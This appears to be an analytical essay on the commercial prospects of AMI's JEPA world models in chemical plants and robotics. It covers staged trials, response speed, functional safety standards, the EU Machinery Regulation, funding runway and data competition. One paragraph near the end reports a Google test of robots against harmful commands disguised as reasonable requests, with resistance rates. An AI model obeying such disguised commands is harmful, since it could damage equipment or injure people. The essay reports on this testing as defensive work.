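Siemens, Honeywell, Emerson, ABB and Yokogawa all sell control systems to chemical plants, and Siemens also supplies process simulation. An operator can already use a digital twin, built from equations for reactions and heat flow, to predict what will happen if the reactor receives 5% more feed, so AMI's promise to predict the results of actions would be familiar.

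AMI would have more to offer where equations describe the process poorly. A camera might show that a flame is burning unevenly or that powder is beginning to clump before the plant's ordinary readings do. A JEPA could combine the images with the sensor data and predict which setting would prevent a bad batch. But established suppliers can also add machine learning to their equations, so AMI would have to beat an improved version of the present system. Siemens has another source of such technology through its investment in PhysicsX.

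AMI's offer to a plant could be narrow at first. If clumping ruined 20 batches a year at $100,000 each, a model that prevented half of those losses would save the plant $1 million a year. The manager could buy it for those savings without believing in a universal world model.

### What a buyer needs before a model may control equipment

A cautious buyer would begin by running the model without connecting its output to the machine. Engineers would compare its predictions with what happened and its suggested settings with those of the existing controller. Next, an operator might approve each suggestion. The model would change settings itself only after these steps, and within fixed limits.

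A short trial can miss the events that matter most. If a plant has a serious disturbance twice a year on average, at unpredictable times, the chance that a one-month trial includes none is e^(−2/12), or about 85%. AMI's model could perform perfectly in such a trial, and there would still be no evidence of how it behaves in an emergency. The buyer could add old records and simulated faults to the trial, but those need careful checking too.

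How fast the model must respond depends on the job. These are typical rates, and individual machines vary:

| Job | How often it needs a decision | Are current JEPA planners fast enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling a motor | Hundreds or thousands of times a second | No |
| Moving a robot around people and changing objects | Several times a second | Not in the published robot tests |
| Setting targets for a slow chemical process | About once a minute | Probably |
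| Planning maintenance | Once a day or less | Yes |

V-JEPA 2 takes 16 seconds to plan each action. That delay would be harmless in a furnace that warms by 1 degree a minute, because the temperature would change by less than 0.3 degrees. But if the pressure in a vessel could rise by 1 bar a second, it could rise by 16 bar during the same delay.

The model also has to work with controllers already on site. It would need to read their data, send targets in a format they accept, and hand back control smoothly if it stopped working. Physical Intelligence runs its models over the internet and acknowledges that some early users had connection problems. A wheel loader can usually stop when it loses its connection, but stopping a chemical reaction may take hours. That gives AMI another reason to install its model at the plant.

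钛媒体's *机器人领域的OpenAI，来了？*, a Chinese report on Physical Intelligence's service, lists the difficulties of selling robot models: installation on private computers, project-by-project work, data rules, and responsibility when the customer decides whether to accept the finished system. A research company like AMI would have to learn to handle them all. For example, the contract would have to specify whether AMI, the integrator or the plant would pay if a model ruined a batch.

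AMI would also have to agree with each plant, as with Samsung, on what it could do with the data and any model trained on it. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given users of connected machines the right to obtain the data those machines produce and share it with another company. A factory can therefore often get its machine's data for a project with AMI even if the machine's maker would prefer to keep it.

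Federated learning might let AMI learn from several plants without collecting their raw records. Each plant trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends back only the changes to the model's parameters, which a central computer combines. Project Tapestry uses this method, according to *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026), an article on LeCun's appearance at an AI conference in Seoul. The method would suit AMI's plans, but parameter changes can still reveal something about the data, and models from plants with completely different sensors would be hard to combine.

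### Functional safety and the EU Machinery Regulation

Functional safety is the engineering of systems that must work correctly to prevent harm, such as a switch that shuts off an overheating reactor. The main international standard is IEC 61508, and related standards cover process plants (IEC 61511) and machinery (IEC 62061 and ISO 13849). IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four levels. At the second level, a function that operates continuously must have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

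Testing alone can hardly prove that. To show it with 95% confidence, a system would have to run without a dangerous failure for about:

3 / (1 failure per 1,000,000 hours) = 3,000,000 hours

That is 342 years of running one machine day and night, or almost three and a half years with 100 machines. Engineers instead analyse the design, use simple and well-understood parts, and add backups. A neural network with millions of parameters is very hard to analyse this way.

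AMI's easiest answer is to keep its model out of the safety function and rely on a separate shutdown system, like the heater's cut-off switch in the tank example. AMI would still have to show that its model didn't constantly trigger the shutdown, because constant shutdowns would be safe but expensive.

The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which covers factory robots and most other industrial machines, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The Next Web gives this date but mistakenly says the rules were sixteen months away. They were four months away when Skild announced its revenue in September 2026.

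By law, machine-learning systems that have self-evolving behaviour and perform safety functions will need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to check products. The article describes the requirement more broadly, as applying to both AI safety functions and machines with "self-evolving behaviour". A robot that uses AI to choose which bracket to pick up doesn't automatically need this approval if a conventional system handles safety. If the AI decides whether a person is too close, the robot may well need it. It is less clear how the rule treats a model that developers train once and then freeze.

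Other parts of the regulation could affect AMI even without that approval. A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. These requirements suit a planner with firm limits on its actions, but they fit badly with AMI's ambition to build one system for nearly any job, because someone has to define the task. A factory that adds AMI's software to an old machine could take on a manufacturer's legal duties if the change creates new risks that call for extra protection.

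The regulation doesn't cover aircraft, so an engine in flight would need approval under aviation rules. For factory robots, AMI has one small advantage in being late, because its research year ends after the new rules start and it can design its first product to meet them. Skild hasn't said whether it sells in Europe, but European factories are already trying robots from other suppliers. In January, a British company's humanoid moved about 60 containers an hour during an eight-hour shift at a Siemens plant in Erlangen.

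Instructions in ordinary language create another safety problem, because someone could disguise a harmful command as a reasonable request. 凤凰网 reports that Google published a test for this along with its new robot model. Gemini 4 Argon, a different Google model, resisted 99.5% of the attacks, while an older robotics model resisted 82%. A JEPA that accepts only a target temperature or a photograph would avoid many such attacks, though AMI would lose that advantage if it added a language model to take instructions.

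### How long would $1.03 billion last?

AMI hasn't published its spending. The following rates are illustrations, based on a cost of $500,000 per employee and the rest of the budget going on computing and other expenses:

| Spending per year | What it might cover | Time until $1.03 billion runs out | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | 100 people and $100 million of computing and other costs | 6.9 years | January 2033 |
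| $300 million | 200 people and $200 million of computing and other costs | 3.4 years | August 2029 |
| $500 million | 300 people and $350 million of computing and other costs | 2.1 years | April 2028 |

The dates assume that spending began in March 2026 and that AMI earns nothing. If Nabla's higher total of more than $1.2 billion is right, the money would last about a sixth longer.

LeCun hopes to have "fairly universal" systems between March 2029 and March 2031. If AMI spends $150 million a year, it could reach the end of that period without raising more money. At $300 million a year, its money would run out near the beginning of the period, and at $500 million, almost a year before the period begins. PhysicsX already employs more than 300 people, so spending $500 million a year would not be extravagant for a company with both a research laboratory and engineers working with customers.

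AMI's spending will probably rise as it grows. If it spent $100 million in the first year and doubled its budget every year, it would spend $700 million in three years. The remaining $330 million would last about five months of the fourth year, at $800 million a year. AMI would run out of money in August 2029, the same month as if it spent a steady $300 million a year. It would need to start looking for new investors at least a year earlier.

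Its rivals show that investors don't always insist on revenue first:

| Company | Customers and deployments | Revenue | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skild AI | Hundreds of robots at more than 60 companies | $100 million run rate | $14 billion in January 2026 |
| Physical Intelligence | Development partners and users of a test service | None by October 2026 | $11.5 billion earlier in 2026; in talks at about $20 billion |
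| PhysicsX | Industrial customers; number not published | Doubled in a year; amount not published | $2.4 billion in June 2026 |
| AMI | No paying customers announced | None announced | $4.5 billion in March 2026 |

Physical Intelligence could raise money without sales because its robots had done well in public tests and outside developers wanted its models. AMI might do the same with a convincing demonstration on real equipment. Without one, AMI would be asking investors to fund the same idea they funded in March 2026, while its rivals could show customers.

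AMI can't count on matching its rivals' budgets either. Skild raised about $1.4 billion in January, according to Bloomberg's *Robotics Startup Skild AI Valued Above $14 Billion in New Round* (2026), and Google can pay for robotics research with money from its other businesses. AMI therefore has to choose its markets carefully, which is difficult because it wants to serve almost all of them.

### Can a better model overtake companies that started earlier?

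Companies that sell early can learn from failures that nobody would think to create in a laboratory. Physical Intelligence describes a cycle of collecting demonstrations, training the model, testing it on the robot, and using the failures to decide what to record next. Its partners' problems included inside-out clothes and an ingredient that wouldn't stay in a scoop.

If Skild had 500 robots, each working 4,000 hours a year, they would produce 2 million hours of data annually, about 300 times as much as Meta used to train RoboJEPA.

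But most of those hours would be as repetitive as video of Toyota's welding robots, and only the small share in which something unusual happens would be valuable. Skild also may not have the right to use all of those hours.

This Week in Robotic Learning, a newsletter, warns that laboratories building general world models, including AMI, lack customer feedback because nobody yet knows who should buy their models. But it also notes that OpenAI had no customer feedback in 2019, when an outsider might have thought its researchers had no direction. A few years later, a general language model replaced many specialised products.

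The comparison is encouraging for AMI, but OpenAI could train on text that was already on the internet. The internet has plenty of video too, but hardly any of it records the settings of a furnace or the force of a robot's grip, so AMI has to get that data from customers.

Better methods can still make old data less valuable. Suppose a model's error falls in proportion to N^(−0.2), where N is the amount of useful data. Ten times as much data would then reduce the error by 37%. A newcomer whose method reduced error by the same 37% without extra data would match a rival with ten times as much. Skild's claim that one video demonstration is now as useful as about 380 training examples is some evidence that this can happen. If that is right, a competitor with a similar method would need far fewer recordings than Skild once did.

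If AMI published a better method, Skild and Physical Intelligence could also adopt it, combine it with their own field data, and offer the result to customers who already trust them. AMI's lead might last only until a competitor's engineers reproduced the work.

The early sellers therefore have a strong position in robotics, where what they learn from one warehouse can help in the next. Their data would be of little use in a chemical plant. Each plant operator keeps its own data, so nobody has a large action-labelled collection from many such plants, and AMI's late start is less of a disadvantage there. Siemens and the other control suppliers have a different advantage, because their equipment already collects the data and carries out the commands. AMI could compete with them, but partnering with one might get its model into a working plant sooner.
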